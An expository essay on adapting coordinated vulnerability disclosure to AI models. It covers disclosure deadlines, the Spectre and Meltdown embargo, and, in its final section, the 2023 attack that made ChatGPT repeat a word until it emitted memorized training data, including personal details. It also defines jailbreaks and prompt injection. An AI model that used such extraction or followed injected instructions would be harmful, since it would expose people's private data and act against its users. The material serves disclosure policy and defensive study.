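# Adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure from software to AI models

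## How software flaws are disclosed, and what counts as a flaw in an AI model

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time or after a deadline. A vulnerability is a defect in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. Security researchers, software vendors and public coordination centres developed the practice over about three decades, largely through disputes about it. People who find flaws in AI models have since adopted it. How well it suits AI models depends on the problems it was developed to solve and on some conditions that software usually meets.

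### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. In response, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, where anyone could report a vulnerability. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors and in its early years generally published only once a fix existed. Many researchers came to think that this favored vendors too much. Vendors had little reason to hurry if a flaw would stay unpublished until they fixed it, and administrators kept running machines they didn't know were vulnerable. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people posted vulnerabilities in detail, often with working attack code. Publishing a flaw's details at once, without waiting for the vendor,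 became known as full disclosure, and a second mailing list took that name in 2002.

Both sides of the debate over publishing the details of software flaws had a point. Publication lets administrators switch off the affected feature the same day, but it also shows attackers how to exploit bugs they could never have found themselves. Which effect is larger depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw, and nobody could measure that.

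In October 2000, CERT/CC took a middle position, announcing on Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, thought even that was too slow. He told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he granted that CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC argues that a shorter limit would not produce faster fixes, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues against keeping quiet until a fix arrives, because frustrated finders then publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

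According to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*, Microsoft introduced the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (CVD) in 2010 for an arrangement in which finder and vendor negotiate the disclosure date. Google set up its Project Zero team in 2014 to hunt for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products. Its researchers had earlier spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team instead gave vendors ninety days and published on the ninetieth if they had not shipped a fix. Project Zero reserves the name CVD for the older arrangement, though most people now use it for policies with a deadline as well.

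Project Zero then spent years adjusting the rule. In February 2015, after it had disclosed unfixed bugs in Apple and Microsoft products, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). For 2020, it held all details until day 90 even if the patch came on day 20, so that vendors who wanted their users to have time to update would ship early (Willis, 2020). Willis (2021) conceded that vendors had not noticeably sped up, and they kept complaining that details came out before most users had installed the patch. Project Zero therefore adopted "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug and users 30 more to update before the details appeared. In the example that Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives, a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. Willis expected to cut the periods to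 84 and 28 days for 2022, but this did not happen, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 bugs without a patch, and vendors had fixed the other 95.5% under the deadline. Counting only from February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs within ninety days and 238 more within the grace period. Other finders followed Project Zero's example. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a template from the open-source security industry body OpenSSF, sets a ninety-day maximum. Project Zero's figures are good evidence that vendors can meet such a deadline, but weaker evidence that the deadline made software safer overall, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

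Project Zero's typical report describes one of several bugs that an attacker must chain together, and turning that bug into a reliable attack takes a lot of further work. The team defended publishing unpatched bugs by reasoning that anyone capable of this work could find a comparable bug unaided.

### A Windows bug, from private report to advisory

Many cases in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log of the team's reports, are uneventful. In one, the team reported a Windows bug to Microsoft on July 23, 2026. Microsoft shipped a fix 19 days later, on August 11, its regular monthly patch day, and the log lists the same date for the first user device known to have the fix. The 90-day deadline was October 21. Under the rule then in force, the technical details were due thirty days after the fix, on September 10.

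Notification, the step taken on July 23, gives the facts to whoever can change the code. Project Zero writes to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix, which assumes that someone is responsible and that the finder can tell who. The report also has to convince a stranger. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, lists the usual contents: the affected versions, a summary of the impact, and steps to reproduce the bug or a proof of concept, meaning a small program that triggers it. An engineer who follows the steps on the same version should see the same failure. This repeatability is needed both for triage, which means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it, and for checking later that the patch worked.

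During an embargo, the finder and vendor keep the flaw secret until a remedy is ready. This gives the vendor a head start on attackers, but only if nobody leaks the flaw and nobody else finds it. Coordinators disagree about how widely to share the secret. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable. Project Zero does not tell third parties by default, because it has seen leaks and slower patch releases when embargoes included more people.

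With a deadline, the vendor no longer decides alone how long the embargo lasts. The rationale is that vendors are slow to fix flaws mostly because they prioritize other work, so pressure helps. The rules allow exceptions when fixes are slow for other reasons. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to technical standards or to the core of an operating system. Project Zero had made ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases by mid-2025, including for Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws disclosed in 2018.

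The preference for a fix before publication rests on the assumption that a patch ends the problem once users have it. The Windows bug's fix was finished and delivered on the same day, but delivery often comes later. Willis (2025) described an "upstream patch gap", in which, for example, a chip maker has finished a fix but phone makers that use the chip have not yet added it to their own updates. To warn those companies, Project Zero began announcing each bug within about a week of reporting it, naming the vendor, product and deadline but giving no technical details. For most fixed bugs in the log, the date when the first user's device received the fix is still "Unknown".

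The last step is to create a public record. The vendor publishes an advisory describing what the bug affects and which update removes it, and the bug receives a number in the shared international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Hospital administrators, scanning tools and newspapers can then use the same number to refer to the bug. CERT/CC's outline of a case ends with the CVE record passing to the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs. Authorized vendors assign numbers for their own products, and CERT/CC assigns them when no vendor can or will. A CVE number works best for a discrete defect in identifiable versions of a product that people hold copies of. OpenAI, for instance, generally assigns them for software it distributes but generally not for problems on its own servers.

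### Ninety days in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand then turned a published patch for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour with a language model's help. This used to take experienced engineers days. In his third example, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors on a serious kernel bug. Within hours third parties published the same class of vulnerability, and no distributor had a patch ready.

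From these cases Anand concluded that the ninety-day window is obsolete and that vendors should treat every critical report as an emergency on arrival. He reasons that if ten honest people report a bug, others have found it and kept quiet, and an embargo does not restrain them. He picked the three cases to make a point, so they do not show how common such cases are, and his React exploit achieved only a denial of service against a test application on his own machine. Broader evidence points the same way, however. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty at 15 times their 2023 level. That is a total rather than a share of all reports, so part of the rise must come from the growth in reports of every kind.

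A high volume of reports also makes embargoes harder to maintain. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, April 2026) describes the problem in large open-source projects for which Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports. The projects already limited embargoes to ninety days. As reports increased, private handling led to more accidental leaks, and developers pasted embargoed bugs into public AI services to get help with fixes. Stanley reasoned that making reports public on receipt would at least let the wider community share the work. His colleagues gave reasons to keep the embargo. One was that searching code with these models is slow and expensive, so "someone else could find it with the same tool" amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any bug. Stanley settled for urging his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary. Phoronix's *Several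 Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* supports his concern about leaks. It reports that Trend Micro's bug-buying programme sent a batch of unpatched bugs to the public list, apparently by mistake. Another finder had reported one of them to kernel developers the week before.

Project Zero abandoned its 90+30 policy on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers now find bugs faster and that several parties are more likely to find the same one. Attackers can also work out an exploit from a patch so quickly that defenders should assume no delay between the two, which means withholding details for thirty days gives a "false sense of secrecy". The team was also finding several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, too many to negotiate individually.

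Under the replacement policy, "Full X", Project Zero publishes every bug X days after the report, fixed or not. X is 90 now, 60 from February 2, 2027 and 30 from January 3, 2028. There is no longer a grace period. The terms, set out in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), include three exceptions: bugs already under attack, bugs whose details others have published, and bugs the vendor asks to have published. In rare cases, hardware bugs may still get extra time. Severity does not affect the date, because more serious bugs are no more likely to be found.

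The first stage of this policy repeats the 2020 rule, which Project Zero dropped after a year because vendors had not shipped patches any earlier. The team has since changed its estimate of what attackers can do, but the new estimate can count against the policy as well as for it. If turning a bug report into an attack now takes little effort, the old defence of publishing unpatched bugs, that the remaining work would deter most attackers, is weaker. A shorter deadline is then an improvement only if attackers would have found the bug anyway, or if the threat of publication makes vendors fix bugs faster. Both seem plausible for heavily searched software such as the Linux kernel, but the case for a shorter deadline looks much weaker for obscure products.

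Vendors raised a similar objection when Project Zero consulted them. They warned that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed bugs and push companies to fix Project Zero's finds before more serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* also records a fear that some vendors might stop trying. The team adopted the phased schedule as a concession to vendors. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, worries about the maintainers, who "are just going to burn out and give up". The same article cites the firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

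The Linux kernel project went further than Project Zero for bugs found with AI. Its revised reporting guide sends them through the public process with no embargo. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) dates the revised guide to version 7.4. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), the reason is that so many people find the same bugs that secrecy only delays the fix.

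AI developers have also had to write disclosure rules, because their models now find bugs in other people's software. Anthropic adopted the ninety-day norm. Under the March 2026 terms of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details with defenders after ninety days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, and to withhold the full technical account for 45 days after the patch. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

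Those terms apply to reports made before January 1, 2027. For later reports, Anthropic has cut the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic gave much the same reasons as Project Zero but set different rules. Its deadline depends on severity, and it still waits between the release of a patch and the publication of full details, a delay Project Zero regards as useless.

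OpenAI has no ninety-day policy and states in its terms, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." It usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, with broad exceptions for active exploitation, an unresponsive vendor, a vendor who has not acted with appropriate diligence, and the public interest. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company made this choice because it expects AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair properly. Anthropic and Project Zero considered the same increase in bugs and concluded that vendors should have less time.

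| Finder or coordinator | Publication after the report | Details once a patch exists | Bugs already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patched or not | No separate rule | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, patched or not; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | No separate wait | Google's 7-day policy |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days, or on release of a patch | Full account after 45 days | 7 days |
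| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | Full account after 30 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed date; usually with consent | No fixed date | May publish without consent |

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies in the table cover bugs in other people's products. Neither sets a date for publishing flaws that outsiders find in Claude or ChatGPT.

### The parts of an AI product and the flaws they can have

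An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant has several layers. The trained weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Because the weights are not written as lines of code, an engineer cannot look up the line responsible for a bad answer. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's text, for example to discuss only the deployer's products. The application around these components is ordinary software. It includes the chat window, the user accounts, and the connections that let the model read mail, search the web or run code.

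Some of these layers are easier to change than others. Programmers can patch a bug in the application in the usual way, and CVD applies to it without adjustment. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Changing the weights requires further training, then tests to find out what else the training changed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, one update reaches every user at once and there is no patch gap, but a developer that has released the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

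A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. According to SecurityBrief, a trade news site, the danger of prompt injection grows with agents, which are AI systems that browse and take actions while processing other people's content.

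Many jailbreaks make a model produce output that violates the developer's policy, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any system and the code runs as its programmers intended. These jailbreaks don't involve a vulnerability in the older, software sense. Proposals for "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure" take their name from the broader term "flaw", which means conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other harm. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its bug bounties, with a separate safety programme for issues that pose real risks of abuse but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

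The software disclosure procedure is designed for flaws that have one owner. In an AI product, the weights may come from one company, the system prompt and application from a second, and a document containing a hidden instruction from a third party. The finder cannot tell from a harmful answer which layer should have stopped it. If the weakness comes from training methods used across the industry, the finder may need to notify every developer, including some that compete with one another and some that have already released their weights publicly.

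The procedure also relies on a repeatable test. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then a violation. A developer may also have changed a hosted model between the finder's test and the vendor's. Similarly, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in its study *Securing AI* that systems that adapt to each user can have flaws that appear for one user and not for the next. CSET also judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons, but it reached that view before millions of people were using chatbots.

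The most doubtful assumption is that a patch ends the problem. CSET found that patches for machine-learning systems often only partly repair a flaw, and either cost a lot of money or significantly reduce performance. Security engineers call a change that removes the cause of a flaw a fix, and one that only makes the flaw harder to exploit a mitigation. A new classifier that catches a published jailbreak is a mitigation, and a reworded version of the attack may get past it. CSET advised expecting slow and imperfect repairs, and writing disclosures for a system's users as well as its vendor, since the users may have to live with the flaw.

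## Spectre and Meltdown: a flaw in a whole class of processors

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit the way modern processors save time. Operating system updates could largely block Meltdown, but only partial mitigations were available for Spectre when it was published. Spectre follows from a design principle that Intel, AMD and ARM all use. This makes it a class-wide flaw, meaning one that no single vendor can remove because many products share the design behind it. The companies involved had kept both attacks secret for seven months, until visible changes to Linux and Windows revealed them.

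### How speculative execution leaks data

A processor works much faster than the main memory that holds its data. Fetching one value can take several hundred clock cycles, and speculative execution keeps the processor from sitting idle while it waits. When a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts which path the program will take, based on what happened at that point before, and continues along it. It keeps the work if the prediction was right. Otherwise, it restores its earlier state and takes the other path. Chip designers assumed that wrong predictions had no security implications, because the program never receives their results.

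However, the processor does not restore everything. Data that it fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache, a small, fast memory close to its core that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so an attacker who times reads can tell which memory locations the discarded work touched. Security researchers call an indirect source of information like this a side channel. They had known since at least 2005 that cache timing could reveal encryption keys.

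*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) combined the two effects. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and checks that a requested position is within the list before reading the item there. The attacker makes valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then requests a position far outside the list when the list's length is not in the cache. While the processor waits for the length, it reads whatever is at that position, perhaps one character of a password, and uses the character to choose a second memory location to load. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the work, but the second location stays in the cache. The attacker times reads to find out which location was loaded, works out the character from it, and repeats the process for the next character.

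The program in this example has no bug, since its check is correct and runs as written. Kocher and colleagues made such attacks work on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the memory of the browser running it. In a second form of Spectre, the attacker trains the processor to predict a jump to another piece of the victim's code, which then leaks the data.

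Jann Horn (2018) of Project Zero found the same flaws independently. From inside a virtual machine, he read the memory of the host computer at about 1,500 bytes a second, after 10 to 30 minutes of setup. This is slow, but most passwords and encryption keys are shorter than 1,500 bytes. Cloud companies rent virtual machines on one computer to many customers, and their business depends on no customer being able to read the host's memory.

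### Why an update could stop Meltdown but not Spectre

Meltdown exploits a narrower flaw in how processors block access to kernel memory. The kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps its data in memory that ordinary programs may not read, and it usually has a map of the machine's entire memory, including other programs' data. When a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor raises an error. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) showed that Intel processors going back to at least 2010 ran some of the program's next instructions before the error took effect. Those instructions could use the forbidden value and leave a trace of it in the cache.

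Operating systems had kept the kernel's memory in every program's address map and relied on the processor to refuse access. A change called KAISER, later renamed kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), removes nearly all of that memory from the map while a program is running, so Meltdown can't read it. A few locations have to stay because the processor needs them to switch into the kernel, and Meltdown can still read those. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), KAISER's designers built it to stop an attack that revealed where the kernel sits in memory, but it also worked against Meltdown. KPTI is a mitigation that leaves the processor unchanged, but it puts almost everything worth stealing out of Meltdown's reach.

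KPTI does not help against Spectre. In a Spectre attack, the victim program reads its own memory, which it is allowed to do, so the operating system cannot prevent the attack by hiding that memory. The attack works because the processor's predictions leave traces, and a processor that made no predictions would be much slower.

Kocher and colleagues found a problem with each countermeasure they considered. Some instructions appear to halt speculation on Intel chips, but having a compiler add one at every branch in a program would "severely degrade performance". Protecting only the security-critical routines would leave an attacker free to use the rest of the program. Either approach would require developers to recompile their old software. Keeping speculative work out of the cache would not be enough, because that work also affects the timing of other operations, such as multiplication. They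 concluded that changes to software or to microcode, the low-level instructions that a chip maker can update, were "stop-gap measures", and that a sound solution needed new processor designs.

The chip makers did not concede that their products were defective. In a statement that Horn published with his findings, Intel said the attacks rely on "common properties of modern microprocessors" and do not mean that a processor is working outside its specification. Arm also said the feature was working as intended. Both were right in a sense, because the specifications did not cover what discarded work might reveal. Intel began to fill this gap during the embargo. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, its engineers told the researchers that they would redefine one instruction to guarantee that it blocked speculation.

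The mitigations also slow computers down. KPTI adds work each time a program calls the kernel, so the slowdown depends heavily on what the machine is doing. On January 2, 2018, while benchmarking was still under way, The Register gave a rough estimate of 5 to 30 percent for Intel machines. That estimate covers only the kernel change, and people often repeat it as if it were a measurement.

### A seven-month embargo

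Horn reported the two forms of Spectre to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. His first report left out Meltdown, which reads kernel memory directly, because he thought such reads were unlikely to work. He tested and reported it later. Project Zero's usual ninety-day deadline would have fallen at the end of August, but the team extended it twice, first to January 3, 2018 and then to January 9, according to Alphabet's letter to Congress as reported in Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs from Government Officials*. SecurityWeek, which reviewed the companies' letters, attributes the extensions to the complexity of the flaw and its mitigations. The final deadline was 222 days after the first report, about two and a half times the usual period.

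Project Zero told only the chip makers and left them to notify everyone else. It said in its email that it had not told Google, its own parent company, but the chip makers overlooked that sentence and assumed Google knew. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team described the episode in a conference talk covered by SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). He said he heard about the flaws only in mid-July, 45 days after the report. Google's *Answering your questions about "Meltdown" and "Spectre"* says its engineers began work in June. Both could be true if another part of Google heard first.

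Intel (2018) described its disclosure process in a letter to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A core group of companies developed the mitigations first. Intel then told certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, only what they needed to know to install the mitigations, on condition that they kept this confidential until January 9. It had to involve these customers because it sells components and depends on other companies to deliver updates to users. It planned to brief governments before the publication date.

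Other organisations that needed the information got it late or not at all. Developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, learned of the flaws in late December, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. When the flaws became public, they could not estimate when they would have patches. The cloud company DigitalOcean told its customers that Intel's embargo had significantly limited its ability to understand the impact. CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from the public announcement.

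Intel argued that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without producing mitigations any faster. It had seen no sign of attacks, and it considered the risk to power plants and similar sites low because their control systems rarely run untrusted programs. This is a reasonable argument for not telling power plants, which could not have written a mitigation anyway, but it is much weaker for FreeBSD, whose developers had to write their own, and for a cloud company that rents virtual machines to strangers.

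The leak came from the mitigations, because Linux developers work in public and anyone could watch them overhaul the way the kernel handles memory. KAISER's original purpose gave them a harmless explanation for the change, but it seems a weak reason for a hurried rewrite that slowed computers down. Microsoft also put similar changes into test versions of Windows in November and December. Lipp and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the activity around the KAISER patch prompted their research. They reported their findings to the vendors, but an attacker reading the same patches could have made the same discovery.

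On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) described the kernel changes and attributed them to a design flaw in Intel's chips. Google published the next day, six days ahead of schedule. Linton and Parseghian (2018) explained in *Today's CPU vulnerability* that it did so because press reports and speculation among researchers had raised the risk of exploitation.

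Intel told Congress that "significant mitigations" were already in place by then. Google had updated many of its own products and listed up-to-date Nexus and Pixel phones as protected. But Intel's chief executive, Krzanich, was still promising in his *Security First Pledge* to issue updates by January 15 for at least 90 percent of the processors Intel had introduced in the past five years, and for the rest by the end of the month. Some users would probably have lacked complete updates even if the flaws had stayed secret until January 9.

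### The questions in Congress

The House committee wrote to Intel, Apple, Amazon, AMD, ARM, Google and Microsoft on January 24 and published their replies on February 22, according to SC Magazine. The companies said they had followed standard industry practice. The committee had written that the case showed "the need for additional scrutiny" of disclosures involving many parties, The Hill reported in *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*.

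The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the disclosure on July 11, 2018. Senators were most upset that Intel had reportedly told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator Bill Nelson called this "totally unacceptable" (Bay News 9, 2018). The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before January 3, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate the disclosure (MeriTalk).

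The senators' complaint is stronger on CERT/CC than on China. Any company that makes computers or runs a large cloud service may need early notice to protect its users, and some of those companies are Chinese. But the vendors also left out CERT/CC, an experienced coordinator that might have noticed FreeBSD was missing from the list. CyberScoop reported from the hearing that lawmakers were also concerned about leaks from so wide an embargo, a risk that a coordinator would not have removed.

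Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, also wrote to CERT/CC about how people describe such flaws. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they worried that imprecise language could give companies and users "a false sense of security". Nelson illustrated the problem at the hearing when he said that the vulnerabilities seemed to have been "patched reasonably well", because Google and Microsoft had already found another set of related flaws.

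### The variants that followed

The original finders had anticipated some of the later attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggested that an attacker might mistrain the processor's predictions for return instructions, which send a program back to where it left off. Horn had tried something similar without a conclusive result. Before the end of 2018, two research groups had published attacks of this kind, and Horn had reported a fourth variant, in which the processor reads an old value from memory before a newer one has replaced it. *Automatic Detection of Speculative Execution Combinations* (2022) cites all three.

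The discoveries continued with Retbleed in 2022 and Phantom in 2023, both cited in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026). Retbleed exploited the return instructions that one of the main 2018 mitigations had substituted for vulnerable jumps. Engineers had considered these instructions much safer. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed two more attacks, Branch Privilege Injection in May and VMScape in September.

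Work on the first variant of Spectre hasn't finished either. *dfence* (2026) proposes new barriers against speculation that combine hardware and software, and this variant is one of its main targets. Eight years earlier, Kocher and colleagues had already described the trade-off between placing barriers everywhere and placing too few. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) constructs Spectre attacks for cloud services using timers on other machines. It also describes earlier work that stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox.

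These later papers show that a vendor cannot close a case like Spectre on the day it releases an update. Each variant may need its own mitigation, and vendors may need another embargo to prepare it. The papers do not show that the 2018 mitigations were useless, because an attack that works in a laboratory, on a particular chip and with software prepared for it, may be of little use to a criminal with easier methods.

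### What carries over to AI models

Spectre offers a precedent for publishing a flaw that nobody can fix. Project Zero waited for the first mitigations before publishing, and the researchers wrote openly about what these left exposed. Waiting for a fix would have meant waiting for new processor designs and then for people to replace billions of devices. Someone who finds a jailbreak that developers can make harder to use but cannot eliminate could follow the same rule. They would give developers time to prepare safeguards, but would not keep the flaw secret indefinitely just because its cause could not be removed.

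Naming the class was also useful because the CVE number for the first form of Spectre covers processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, so a hospital with machines from all three could look up one problem. Later researchers sorted new attacks by the prediction mechanism they exploit, which made it easier to tell a new variant from a repeat of an old one. A common name could similarly make it easier to look up attacks that succeed against several developers' models and to recognize repeats.

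An embargo among AI developers would probably leak in different ways. Linux developers had to make their changes in public, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard classifier without revealing the code. However, someone who finds a flaw in released model weights might have to notify many developers who have modified and redistributed the model, and the chip makers had trouble keeping track of a much shorter list of recipients.

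The comparison with AI models is weakest on reproducibility. Horn published his code and listed the exact processors he had tested and the operating system version that one of his attacks required. Lipp and colleagues reproduced Meltdown on nine set-ups, with error rates of 0.02 to 0.03 percent. A vendor could run the same test before and after an update to see whether the leak had stopped. A language model's answers are partly random, so a few refusals after an update are poor evidence that the update worked.

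Researchers also understood why Spectre worked, which let Kocher and colleagues predict variants that nobody had built and rule out untried mitigations. But chip makers had not documented many of the relevant details, and Horn warned that much of his account of the hardware was speculation based on observed behaviour. Still, researchers understood Spectre far better than they usually understand a jailbreak. Someone who finds a jailbreak can show that certain words get past a model's safeguards, but often cannot explain why or predict which other wordings would work after a developer blocks those.

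Publishing everything is also a harder example to follow for AI models. Kocher and colleagues printed example code in their paper even though they called the available countermeasures stop-gaps. An attacker still had to get code running on the victim's machine and adapt the method to the victim's software, whereas a reader can use some jailbreaks just by copying the text into a chat window.

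## ChatGPT's training data, 2023: a ninety-day deadline for a flaw in trained weights

In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities found a way to make ChatGPT output passages it had memorized during training, some of which contained people's phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, ninety days later. OpenAI blocked the method, but the memorized passages remained in the model's weights. That December, several of the same researchers reported a different flaw to OpenAI and Google, and the companies fixed most of it by restricting one feature of their programming interfaces. Both cases followed the ninety-day procedure, but its results depended on whether the fix required changing the interface or the weights.

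### What the researchers extracted

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and it memorizes some passages word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this memorized text an outsider could recover. They called a passage extractable if someone without access to the training data could write a prompt that made the model output it exactly. They began with nine models whose training data is public and generated a billion tokens (usually words or parts of words) from each. About 0.2 to 1.4 percent of the tokens belonged to memorized passages.

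ChatGPT looked much safer. When the team tested gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind it, only 0.02 percent of 50 million tokens came from text they could match. OpenAI had trained this model further to act as a helpful assistant, so it tended to answer a prompt, whereas a model without that training would continue it.

The researchers then discovered that asking the model to repeat a single word many times could make it "diverge". It would repeat the word for a while, then switch to unrelated text, a small part of which came straight from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included paragraphs from novels, computer code and the personal details of dozens of people. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9 percent contained personal information the model had memorized.

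OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so to show that the model hadn't made these passages up, the researchers combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and searched it for matches. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose this threshold by checking news articles written after the datasets were assembled. Apart from direct quotations, none shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the older text, and the team doubled that figure to be safe. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 memorized examples, while the automatic check had found only 70, so the automatic count is probably too low.

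Nasr and colleagues' estimate of the total is less certain. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They thought the true figure was closer to hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as a much smaller open model's.

The matching also made the report unusually easy to verify. A long exact match with a document older than the model is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one such output was good evidence of memorization and OpenAI didn't need to see the same passage twice. Jailbreak reports are harder to verify because one harmful answer shows little about how often the jailbreak works.

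### Ninety days, and an exploit that was already public

The ninety-day period began well after the discovery. According to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on July 11 while working on an unrelated paper. The researchers understood it only on July 31, when they first matched the output against a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper thirty days later, and also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

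Nasr and colleagues mention in a footnote that several independent researchers came across the same trick in early August, and they link to one of the posts on Twitter. These researchers did not realize that the strange text was training data. The behaviour was therefore public weeks before OpenAI received the report, and the embargo could keep only its significance secret. This gave less protection than the embargo's dates suggest, although an attacker who saw the post would still have had to recognize the text as training data.

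Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for working with them on a mitigation and said they believed it was safe to publish. Reporters who tried the attack got different results. ChatGPT refused the request in a test described in 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, but The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the attack still produced a result on a version of GPT-3.5 accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The tests were informal, but the second suggests that hosted models can have a patch gap too, when a developer's update does not reach customers of another company that runs the same model.

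### What OpenAI blocked and what stayed in the weights

The researchers explained in their post that "patching an exploit" is different from fixing the underlying vulnerability. The exploit was the request to repeat a word, which OpenAI could stop by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a lot of text and that users could make it stop behaving like an assistant. They compared this to a website whose database accepts malicious commands. A firewall can reject any request that contains one known command, but the database will still accept others.

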